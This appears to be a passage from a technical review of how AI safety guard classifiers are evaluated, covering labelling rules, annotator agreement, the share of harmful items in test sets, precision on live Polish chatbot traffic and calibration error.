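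On OpenAI Moderation they also measured how much the policy text helped.

| Setup | AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with Meta's own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and 2–4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation service | 0.856 |

Rewriting the input raised the guard's AUPRC by 0.035 in total, enough to beat OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data. The guard still scored well below the 0.945 it reached on Meta's test, so either the rules are hard to convey in a prompt or much of that gap has other causes. AUPRC doesn't measure any benefit from changing the threshold between safe and unsafe.

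Inan and colleagues then trained Llama Guard further on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data, and did the same with Llama 2 7B, the general-purpose model Llama Guard is built on. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data, roughly 1,000 prompts, to match Llama 2 7B trained on all of it. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, so about 70 of those 1,000 would be.

Most of what Llama Guard had learned from Meta's labels carried over to ToxicChat, and a small sample of ToxicChat taught it much of the rest. This is the expected result if the guard could already recognise harm and mainly needed to learn ToxicChat's labelling rules. But the sample also taught it what real users' prompts look like, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar rules from that of unfamiliar text. ToxicChat's test half is also an in-distribution test for the adapted guard.

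The two Aegis guards from 2024 better isolate the effect of the labeling rule. Ghosh and colleagues trained both on the same samples and changed only the label for "Needs Caution" items, marking them unsafe for the strict guard and safe for the permissive one.

| Test | Strict guard, F1 | Permissive guard, F1 | Strict guard, AUPRC | Permissive guard, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
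| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |

The two guards have nearly identical AUPRC scores, so they rank the items about equally well. One labelling decision raises F1 by 0.09 on Aegis and lowers it by 0.09 on OpenAI Moderation. Comparing the two guards on a single test would mainly show which rule the test's annotators had followed.

Newer guards still score lower on ToxicChat than on Aegis 2.0 prompts. In the comparison of 15 guards by Oblakov and colleagues, F1 ranges from 0.18 to 0.61 on ToxicChat and from 0.71 to 0.87 on Aegis 2.0 prompts, with each guard using its own published prompt format. The low share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat also lowers these scores, so mismatched labeling rules explain only part of the difference.

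### Baszta on five kinds of harmless text

Baszta, the small Polish guard whose training pool contained nearly all of PL-Guard, also shows how much a false-positive rate depends on what a test counts as harmless. Górski and colleagues set its thresholds on a mix of safe and harmful texts held out from its own data pool, then kept those thresholds fixed on four outside benchmarks. They did the same for the rival guard Sójka, with thresholds fitted on the same mix.

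| Test set | What counts as harmless | Baszta FPR | Sójka FPR | Baszta F1 | Sójka F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out half of the mixed set | Texts in none of the five categories | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| KLEJ CBD | Posts that aren't cyberbullying | 10.2% | 8.7% | 0.671 | 0.438 |
| HateCheck-PL | Near misses for hate speech, such as replies that condemn it | 33.4% | 66.1% | 0.644 | 0.767 |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | Prompts with the label "unharmful" | 35.7% | 19.7% | 0.562 | 0.475 |
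| BAN-PL | Posts that moderators left up | 85.5% | 23.0% | 0.667 | 0.754 |

On KLEJ CBD and HateCheck-PL, only a flag in the hate category counts. On the other sets, a flag in any category does.

BAN-PL comes from Wykop.pl, a Polish social media site. Its harmful posts are the ones moderators removed, and its "neutral" posts are the ones that stayed up, many of which are full of profanity and insults. Baszta has a category for vulgar language that doesn't require a target, so many of its flags on these neutral posts may be right by its own rules. A guard that flagged every post in an evenly split test set would also get Baszta's F1 of 0.667, and BAN-PL appears to be evenly split.

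Sójka's result rules out blaming BAN-PL's labels and discarding the benchmark. With the same categories, Sójka has a false-positive rate of 23.0% and a higher F1 than Baszta. Górski and colleagues conclude that Baszta's training objective is wrong for this task. Baszta learned to detect harmful language, while BAN-PL labels posts by whether a moderator would remove them. Sójka's training data, which Polish volunteers rated, is closer to that standard.

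Górski and colleagues didn't relabel the neutral posts under the five categories, so it is unclear how many of Baszta's flags are errors under its own policy. Some of Sójka's advantage could come from missing vulgar language that its policy covers.

Differences in labeling rules can't explain all the errors that guard models make on HateCheck-PL. Baszta's hate category is right on only 48% to 61% of the cases where someone quotes hate speech to oppose it. Sójka has the higher F1 on this benchmark, but it flags two-thirds of the harmless cases.

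### How far the annotators agree

Even a guard that follows a test's rules exactly won't score 1.0, because people who apply the same rules disagree. Published agreement figures can be used to estimate a rough ceiling on the score. Suppose that every item has one right label, that half the items are harmful, and that each annotator independently labels an item correctly with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (2a − 1)². The majority of three annotators is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

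| Texts | Published agreement | One annotator right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest prompts | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 | 87% | 95% |
| Aegis conversations | About 74%, presumably not corrected for chance | 85% | 94% |
| PolyGuard sample | Krippendorff's alpha 0.46 | 84% | 93% |

In this model, a guard that always gave the right label would get an F1 of about 0.95 on WildGuardTest prompts. A fourth annotator, scored against the majority of the other three, would get about 0.84. Several guards score between these two numbers, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard at 0.889. A score well above 0.95 would suggest that the guard had learned the annotators' shared habits, which is easiest for a guard trained on labels from the same process.

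Rao and colleagues report a lower kappa for replies, 0.50, and only about one reply in six is harmful. Adjusting the model for that share gives a ceiling of about 0.92. WildGuard scores 0.754 on replies, far below that ceiling, so disagreement between annotators can't account for most of its errors. Rao and colleagues report higher agreement, 0.72, on whether a reply is a refusal, which is an easier question than whether it is harmful.

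These ceilings are approximate. Annotators who misread a rule in the same way agree on a wrong label, which would lower the true ceiling. Rao and colleagues dropped items on which no two annotators agreed and rechecked others by hand, which would raise it.

Both Aegis papers report 74% agreement and a total of 86,736 annotations, so the agreement figure probably comes from a single round of labelling. If it covers the harm category as well as the safe or unsafe verdict, agreement on the verdict alone would be higher.

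In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) report an average alpha of 0.46 over 16 languages, with three annotators and 50 texts per language. But the values in their table range from 0.33 to 0.48 and average about 0.41, which would put the majority-vote ceiling at 91%. Bad translation doesn't explain the disagreement among the annotators, because the majority labels for the English texts and their translations match almost perfectly (alpha 0.94). The annotators checked only a sample, and the labels in the PolyGuard data come from combining WildGuardMix's labels with verdicts from language models.

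Ghosh and colleagues chose the three language models that labelled the replies in Aegis 2.0, and the prompts for those models, by how well the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's. The reply labels therefore lean towards WildGuard's standard of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that labels in public datasets conflict less for replies than for prompts, and this may be one reason.

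### Remedies and what they hide

The most common remedy is to reduce each guard's output to a binary verdict, where a flag in any category counts as unsafe. This matches the decision an operator has to make but discards the reason for the flag. When Górski and colleagues switched HateCheck-PL from the hate category alone to a flag in any category, Baszta's false-positive rate rose from 33.4% to 57.8%, and its F1 also rose, from 0.644 to 0.710. On cases with profanity but no hate, the hate category was correctly off 93% of the time, but at least one category was on 96% of the time. The binary rule turns nearly all of those correct classifications into false alarms. It also penalises guards with broad policies, such as Llama Guard 3, for flagging privacy violations in a dataset that doesn't count them as harmful.

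Merging several criteria into a single label can also hide missed harm. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested four general-purpose language models on moderation datasets, first with merged labels and then with separate criteria for offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions. On one set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of the harmful items under the merged labels. Under the intent criterion alone, it caught 25% of the comments that met the criterion, but its accuracy was 92% because few comments did.

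A second remedy is to score guards only on categories that the datasets share. Harsh and colleagues filtered four datasets down to eight kinds of harm, which cut HarmBench from 400 items to 103 and BeaverTails from 27,186 to 11,553. The filter removed cybercrime, fraud and privacy violations, so the benchmark doesn't test how guards handle them.

A guard's policy may also omit categories that the datasets share. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent texts but only 12% of the profane ones and 19% of the harassing ones. Neither profanity nor harassment is among the 14 hazards in Meta's policy, though Harsh and colleagues treat such low recall as dangerous. These omissions don't explain all of the guard's misses, because it caught only 33% of the hateful texts and 30% of the sexual ones, and Meta's policy covers both categories. However, many of the labels in those two categories are Perspective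 scores above a cutoff, which is a different rule from Meta's.

For the commercial moderation services, Inan and colleagues used a variant that dropped harmful items belonging to categories other than the one being scored. They warn that this can give optimistic results, because it removes some of the items that are hardest to tell apart from the target category.

The third remedy is to relabel a test under a chosen policy. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o label the prompts in the XSafety and MultiJail datasets, once under Llama Guard 3's rules and once under the Aegis rules. They scored each guard against both sets of labels.

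| English prompts | Aegis guard, F1 | Llama Guard 3, F1 | Aegis guard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety, Llama Guard rules | 66.6 | 60.8 | 5.8 |
| XSafety, Aegis rules | 69.5 | 57.5 | 12.0 |
| MultiJail, Llama Guard rules | 90.9 | 79.9 | 11.0 |
| MultiJail, Aegis rules | 90.6 | 79.7 | 10.9 |

On XSafety, each guard scores about three points higher under the rules it was built for, and the gap between the guards is twice as large under one set of rules as under the other. On MultiJail, the choice of rules makes almost no difference, perhaps because nearly all of its prompts are harmful under either set.

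Relabelling replaces the annotators' judgement with a language model's, and the model may apply its own standard of harm instead of the policy in its instructions. If GPT-4o applied both policies in much the same way, the table understates the effect of the rules. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1's scores to derive labels for their three criteria. These labels matched the original OpenAI Moderation labels on 86% of items for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for usable instructions. The mismatches include both GPT-4.1's errors and real differences between the criteria and OpenAI's policy.

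Some developers instead let the operator change the guard's rules. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard that takes a list of harm categories and a sensitivity setting with every request, and criticises Qwen3Guard for offering only a strict and a loose mode. An evaluator can then match the guard to each test's rules, but the score depends on how well the evaluator chose the settings. Publishing scores under two sets of rules, as Kumar and colleagues did, is more informative because readers can see whether a guard's lead depends on the choice of rules.

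## The share of harmful items in the test set

The same guard can get very different scores on two tests that follow the same labelling rules, because one contains a larger share of harmful items. Precision and F1 depend directly on this share, called the prevalence.

Write r for the guard's recall, f for its false-positive rate (FPR) and π for the prevalence. Out of all the items in the test, the guard correctly flags a share πr, wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f and misses a share π(1 − r). Precision is therefore

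precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Putting the same shares into the definition of F1 gives

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)

Suppose a guard catches 85% of harmful items and flags 5% of safe ones. On 10,000 items it does as follows.

| Harmful share | Harmful items caught | Safe items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,500 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 4,250 | 250 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
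| 7% | 595 | 465 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 3% | 255 | 485 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The guard's error rates are the same in every row, but at 3% prevalence about two flags in three are false alarms. At that prevalence, the guard would need an FPR below 2.6% for most of its flags to be right. People who look only at the error rates tend to miss this, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits the idea to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. It also cites Saito and Rehmsmeier, who showed in 2015 that summaries based on precision change with prevalence and that AUROC does not.

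Most benchmarks have a much higher share of harmful items than real chatbot traffic. In WildGuardTest, 754 of the 1,699 labelled prompts (44%) are harmful, according to the WildGuard paper. XSTest is also 44% unsafe, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones according to *ExpGuard* (2026). The share is far lower in data closer to real use. About 7% of ToxicChat is toxic, and *TWGuard* (2026), on a guard for Taiwan, reports an unsafe rate of 7.2% for its pool of local data. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 3.7% of the prompt-reply pairs are harmful.

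Differences in the prevalence of harmful items can explain much of what looks like poor generalisation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard an F1 of 0.889 on WildGuardTest and 0.708 on ToxicChat. Suppose WildGuard's precision and recall on WildGuardTest are both 0.889, which implies an FPR of about 9%. With the same recall and FPR at a prevalence of 7%, its F1 would be 0.58, so 0.708 is better than expected. The predicted F1 depends heavily on the balance between precision and recall. If recall on WildGuardTest were 0.83 and precision 0.96, the prediction would be about 0.75. A drop of this size therefore doesn't by itself show that WildGuard makes more mistakes per item on real users' prompts.

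Publishing recall and FPR for each test avoids the problem, because readers can then calculate precision at any prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, reports precision this way, at a prevalence chosen to match deployment. But the calculation assumes that recall and FPR stay the same across sources of text, and FPR often doesn't. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives an average FPR of 0.06% for Llama-Guard-3-8B on five sets of mostly easy prompts, such as maths problems, coding tasks and science questions. On random prompts from Polish chatbot users, the same guard wrongly flagged 9.3% of all prompts. At a prevalence of 3% and a recall of 85%, those two rates give a precision of 98% and 22%, respectively.

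Safe items in a guard's own test set can also be unusually easy for it. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection. One had an F1 above 0.98 on a held-out part of its own collection but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that Shire and Kim took from public sources. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so this result does not estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary use.

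### What a classifier scores by flagging everything

A classifier that labels every item unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of harmful items in the test set, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). This is the baseline for judging any guard's F1 on that test set.

| Test | Harmful share | Unsafe-class F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 100% | 1.00 |
| PL-Guard | 78% | 0.88 |
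| XSTest prompts | 44% | 0.62 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 44% | 0.61 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.13 |

Macro-F1 penalizes a model that flags everything, because its F1 for the safe class is zero. On PL-Guard, such a model gets a macro-F1 of 0.438 but an unsafe-class F1 of about 0.88, which would look respectable on its own. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano, a general-purpose model, scored a macro-F1 of 0.437 when given one example of each hazard.

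When harm is rare, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even for a useless classifier. If 3.7% of items are harmful, a classifier that passes everything is 96.3% accurate. For this reason, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* gives more weight to AUPRC and unsafe-class F1 than to accuracy or AUROC. That is sensible as long as classifiers are compared on the same test set.

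The most extreme example is Gadzi Język, the Polish benchmark that Górski and colleagues used to choose their final version of Baszta. None of its 520 prompts is safe, and 505 are labeled "crime". A prompt can have several of the five harm labels, so F1 can be averaged in two ways. Micro-F1 pools the decisions about all labels, while macro-F1, as the Baszta paper uses it, is the average of the five categories' F1 scores.

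Górski and colleagues worked out the score of a classifier that puts "crime" on every prompt and never uses another label. Their test split has 333 prompts with 375 harm labels in total, 322 of them "crime". The classifier gets 322 labels right, adds 11 wrong ones and misses 53, so its micro-F1 is

2 × 322 / (2 × 322 + 11 + 53) = 0.910

Sójka scored 0.903 on the same split and Baszta 0.929, each with its thresholds tuned on the rest of the benchmark. Sójka therefore did slightly worse than the constant classifier, which doesn't read the prompt. The order changes on macro-F1, where the constant classifier scored 0.197, Baszta 0.712 and Sójka 0.782. Macro-F1 also has a weakness here, because the vulgar category counts for a fifth of the average but has only four prompts in the whole benchmark.

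### Tests made up only of attacks

If every item in the test set is harmful, there can be no false positives, so precision is 1 and F1 becomes 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall. F1 then depends only on recall and is higher than recall unless recall is 0 or 1. For example, a recall of 50% gives an F1 of 0.67. Such a test contains no harmless prompts, so no score on it can show how often a model flags them (over-blocking).

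Published averages still include these sets. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard in strict mode, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an F1 of 100.0 on HarmBench and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, another set with only harmful prompts. The same guard scores 69.5 on ToxicChat and 68.3 on OpenAI Moderation. Its mean F1 over all seven English prompt benchmarks is 86.0, or 80.6 without HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests.

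An average like that can also affect how a guard is designed. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with separate outputs for general safety, category of harm and jailbreaks. The developers tried several rules for combining them. When any one of the three outputs could block a prompt, the scores on the attack-only sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, rose to 98.7 and 99.3, but the score on OpenAI Moderation, which includes safe text, fell by 6.1 points. They chose a rule that leaves out the jailbreak output. It has the best average over five benchmarks, 0.7 points above the general safety output alone, and its gains are mostly on the two attack-only sets.

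A useful change can lower a model's score on an attack-only test. The first version of Sójka flagged too many texts as crime, so Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for that category. On Gadzi Język, the smaller model's recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7% and its F1 from 0.817 to 0.712. On 3,000 real prompts, the percentages they report work out to 19 false alarms instead of 36, and 66 correct flags instead of 74. The operator has to decide whether 17 fewer false alarms justify missing eight more harmful prompts, but the Gadzi Język score reflects only the drop in detection.

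A guard that never flags anything gets a perfect score on a test set of only harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* uses the 339 harmless NotInject prompts to check that its new guard, LLaDA-Guard, doesn't win on other benchmarks by flagging anything suspicious. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them, and neither did ShieldGemma. In another study, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma passed 95.9% of harmless prompts and caught only 32.2% of harmful ones.

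### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Richard Young, University of Nevada, Las Vegas, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Llama-Guard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young concluded that benchmark scores may mislead because of contamination, and that the drop in accuracy on new prompts should matter more than overall accuracy when people choose a guard.

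The public prompts are 62% harmful (800 harmful and 500 harmless), while the new prompts are 93% harmful (135 harmful and 10 harmless). These counts are inferred because the paper's table of data sources doesn't add up. Its harmless prompts sum to 610, but the printed total is 510, and its sources sum to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. The table of errors by category doesn't list every prompt either, but it gives 800 harmful prompts from public sources and 510 harmless prompts. Subtracting both from 1,445 leaves 135 new harmful prompts, which matches the table of sources. Ten of the 510 harmless prompts are new, so the other 500 are public.

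If the share of harmful items rose from 61.5% to 93.1%, the accuracy of a classifier that flagged everything would rise by the same amount, while the accuracy of one that passed everything would fall from 38.5% to 6.9%. Judged by the change in accuracy, flagging everything would be the best strategy.

Young doesn't report recall separately for the new and public prompts, but his published percentages and counts narrow it to a small range. Llama-Guard-3-8B classified 24.8% of the 145 new prompts correctly, or 36. Up to ten of those could be harmless prompts that it passed, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 19% to 27%. It caught 21.8% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 204, so it caught between 168 and 178 of the 800 public ones, a recall of 21% to 22%. The recall columns below come from this recomputation, not from Young's paper.

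| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall is about the same on both sets. It passes 97.3% of harmless prompts and misses most harmful ones, so its accuracy is lower on the set with almost no harmless prompts. If its recall and false positive rate had been identical on the two sets, the change in the share of harmful prompts alone would have produced an accuracy gap of about 24 points. Young reports a gap of 26.

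Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap of the nine guards in Young's table, 6.5 points, and he names it as the best at generalising. Its recall also barely changes. Its gap is smaller than Llama Guard's mainly because Granite Guardian wrongly flags about a third of harmless prompts, so it has less accuracy to lose when the test set no longer includes them.

Qwen3Guard's recall falls from about 90% to about a third, and the change in the share of harmful items explains only about one point of its 57-point gap. The two larger Granite and Nemotron guards also lose a good deal of recall. These drops are too large to be due to chance in a set of 135 harmful prompts.

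Contamination is only one possible cause, however, because the new prompts differ in kind from the public ones. Of the 800 public harmful prompts, 700 come from two collections of jailbreaks, many of them widely copied, and the other 100 are mostly blunt requests for something harmful. Most of the new prompts put a request in a professional or personal setting that could be innocent. A guard that had never seen a public test item could still do much better on the explicit prompts.

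Some of the new labels would also be hard to defend under a typical guard's policy. The categories that Young counts as harmful include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a plea for a refund after the return period has ended. Young reports very high agreement between annotators on the new prompts (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but annotators can agree that a prompt is an attempt at manipulation even when the rules that Qwen3Guard learned don't prohibit it.

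The new set is also narrow. Two categories, requests framed as research and requests framed as business, make up 75 of its 135 harmful prompts, and prompts in the same category resemble each other. Young wrote the prompts himself and concedes that this may favour styles of attack he expected to work. He also accepts that he can't prove contamination, since the gap could come from unfamiliar data or from overfitting to a style of prompt. A training-data audit, like those described earlier for Baszta and HiveTraceGuard-Pro, would test for contamination, but Alibaba hasn't released Qwen3Guard's training data.

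### Precision on live traffic

Wróbel and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how benchmark scores change when harmful items are scarce. They ran Sójka and several rival guards, at their default settings, on 3,000 random, unfiltered user prompts from Polish chatbot conversations. Two annotators judged each prompt that any guard had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged these prompts separately under each guard's own categories, so no guard lost points for following different rules from Sójka's.

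The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Guard | Prompts flagged | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sójka, 124 million parameters | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.65% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.36% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.82% |

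The guards differ much less in correct flags than in false alarms. Sójka, HerBERT-PL-Guard and the small Qwen guard each found 65 or 66 harmful prompts, though not necessarily the same ones. The Qwen guard raised 27 times as many false alarms as Sójka.

On PL-Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard has a macro-F1 of 0.935 and Llama Guard 3 8B has 0.840, yet on live prompts two-thirds of the first guard's flags and six-sevenths of the second's were wrong. For HerBERT-PL-Guard, the rarity of harmful live prompts is enough to explain the difference. It wrongly flagged 4.7% of the live prompts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nine or ten of PL-Guard's 200 safe items. If it caught even half of the 700 harmful items, it would have at least 350 correct flags and a precision above 97%.

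Wróbel and colleagues attribute the low precision of the multilingual guards to genuine miscalibration on Polish text. The guards' false-alarm rates support this better than their precision does. False alarms were 16.5% of all prompts for Llama Guard 3 1B and 17.2% for the Qwen guard, which would annoy users at any prevalence of harmful prompts. Polish isn't among the eight languages Meta lists for Llama Guard 3. Precision would be modest even for a good guard on this traffic. If 2.5% of prompts are harmful, a guard that catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 2.6% is wrong in about half of its flags.

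Sójka's precision held up because it raised very few false alarms on ordinary prompts. Its test set is about 45% harmful, and Wróbel and colleagues had filtered the collection to favour dangerous subjects, so the safe texts in it are harder to classify than typical traffic. On that test, a version of the small model trained on less data wrongly assigned about 3% of the category labels that didn't apply. The deployed model's false alarms across all five categories came to 0.63% of live prompts.

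Part of Sójka's lead may also come from its training data, which includes other prompts from Polish chatbot users, though not the live prompts themselves. This makes the comparison closer to an in-distribution test for Sójka than for the other models. Sójka also has only five categories, compared with 14 or 15 for the Llama Guard models and HerBERT-PL-Guard, which gives it fewer ways to raise a false alarm.

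Recall can't be calculated from the study because nobody labelled the prompts that every guard let through, but the counts do give an upper limit for Sójka. The earlier version of the small model correctly flagged 74 of the 3,000 prompts under the same categories, so at least 74 were harmful by Sójka's rules. The corrected version correctly flagged 66, so its recall is at most 89% and could be much lower.

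## Decision thresholds and confidence on unfamiliar data

Recall, false-positive rate and F1 all depend on a threshold, which most evaluators leave at 0.5. A guard that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well can still do badly on these metrics if unfamiliar text pushes all its scores to one side of the threshold. Evaluators who instead choose the threshold on the test data can report results that are too good for any operator to reproduce.

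### Calibration and how to measure it

A guard's probability of "unsafe" depends only on z = u − s, the difference between its scores for the tokens "unsafe" (u) and "safe" (s). This difference is the log-odds of "unsafe", so p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and a threshold of 0.5 on the probability is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on z.

The confidence of a verdict is the probability of the label the guard chose, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. A prompt with p(unsafe) = 0.1 gets the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.9. A guard is perfectly calibrated if, among all verdicts with a given confidence, the share that are right equals that confidence.

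Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a guard is from this ideal. The evaluator sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are right and conf_m their average confidence. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width.

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and 80 of them are right. They all fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. If the guard gives another 100 verdicts at 60% confidence and 75 are right, that bin also has a gap of 0.15, in the opposite direction, and the ECE stays at 0.15. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident.

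A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a guard useful. A guard that guesses at random with 50% confidence has an ECE of about zero on a test where half the prompts are harmful. Calibration also depends on prevalence. If 90% of prompts scored 0.90 are harmful on that test, about 22% of prompts with that score are harmful when only 3% of all prompts are harmful.

Comparing the ECE with the error rate can reveal underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the gap in an overconfident bin is at most the share of wrong verdicts in it. Overconfidence can therefore add no more to the ECE than the guard's overall error rate. If the ECE is higher, at least the excess comes from bins where verdicts were right more often than their confidence implied.

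### Nine guards in 2024

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guards on 12 datasets. All nine classify replies, and six also classify prompts. The table shows four of those six and MD-Judge, the best on replies.

| Guard | Mean ECE, seven prompt sets | Lowest | Highest | Mean ECE, four reply sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.8% (OpenAI Moderation) | 18.8% |
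| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6% (SimpleSafetyTests) | 33.4% (Aegis) | 24.0% |
| Aegis guard, permissive | 22.0% | 8.2% (ToxicChat) | 59.4% (HarmBench) | 19.4% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% (OpenAI Moderation) | 68.1% (HarmBench) | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% |

Even the best average ECEs are above 10%, which Liu and colleagues call poor calibration. The spread within each row is a bigger problem for an operator, because a guard's ECE on one dataset is a poor predictor of its ECE on another. Training on the same collection didn't help WildGuard much, as its ECE was 19.7% on WildGuardTest, against 5.0% on XSTest and 12.0% on Aegis.

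Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident. On the WildGuardTest prompts, most verdicts from WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 had a confidence between 90% and 100%, but far fewer were right that often. On SimpleSafetyTests, however, the original Llama Guard was mostly underconfident. It missed 13 of the 100 harmful prompts, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 32.6%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, which was 13%, so at least 19.6 points came from underconfidence.

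In the paper's most striking result, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on HarmBench prompts rewritten by automated attacks. If all of these prompts are harmful, that F1 means WildGuard caught about 87% of them and missed the rest, so overconfidence explains less than half of the ECE. Most of it comes from correct verdicts with too little confidence, unless the paper's F1 and ECE rest on different readings of WildGuard's output. An operator who raised the threshold to reduce false alarms would lose many of those correct verdicts, and the F1 at 0.5 doesn't reflect this.

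Calibration on replies also varied with the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's replies generalise less well, and Meta trained Llama Guard on replies from its own models. But each of the ten groups has only 33 to 69 replies, and small samples inflate ECE because random error in a bin counts as miscalibration. Llama Guard's F1 was also lowest on the Llama 2 replies, at 44.4%, so good calibration and good detection don't necessarily go together.

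### Measurements on newer guards

Hu published a newer comparison in September 2026, though its four guards date from 2024. With half of the items harmful, the average ECE was 0.076 for the Aegis guard, 0.092 for WildGuard, 0.155 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.178 for ShieldGemma. On benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, the guards averaged an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for general-purpose models that Hu prompted to do the same job.

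Hu also computed the ECE of the general-purpose models separately on harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items, usually with high confidence. Its overall ECE of 0.368 averages the two and would be far higher on ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless.

*Safety Reconstructed* reports figures for guards released in 2025. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and uses the difference as z, whereas the other guards predict a label from the text. The table gives ECE on three of the paper's seven test sets and the average over all seven. PHTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The last column is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), which penalizes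 confident mistakes heavily.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest replies | PHTest | Mean ECE | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.9% | 3.2% | 23.5% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 15.5% | 3.4% | 7.0% | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA, Aegis 2.0) | 16.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| WildGuard | 20.6% | 2.1% | 23.8% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
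| LLaDA-Guard | 16.0% | 1.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 0.33 |

Newer guards aren't better calibrated than older ones here. Llama Guard 4 has a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, and its NLL is 3.5 times as high, which suggests it makes some very confident errors. The paper's abstract compares LLaDA-Guard's ECE of 8.8% with Qwen3Guard's 13.8%, but Llama Guard 3 is much closer, at 9.5%.

These numbers aren't comparable with those from 2024. Both papers measured Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the same three public prompt sets, but the newer expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 35% to 60% lower.

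| Guard and test | ECE, Liu and colleagues | ECE, *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
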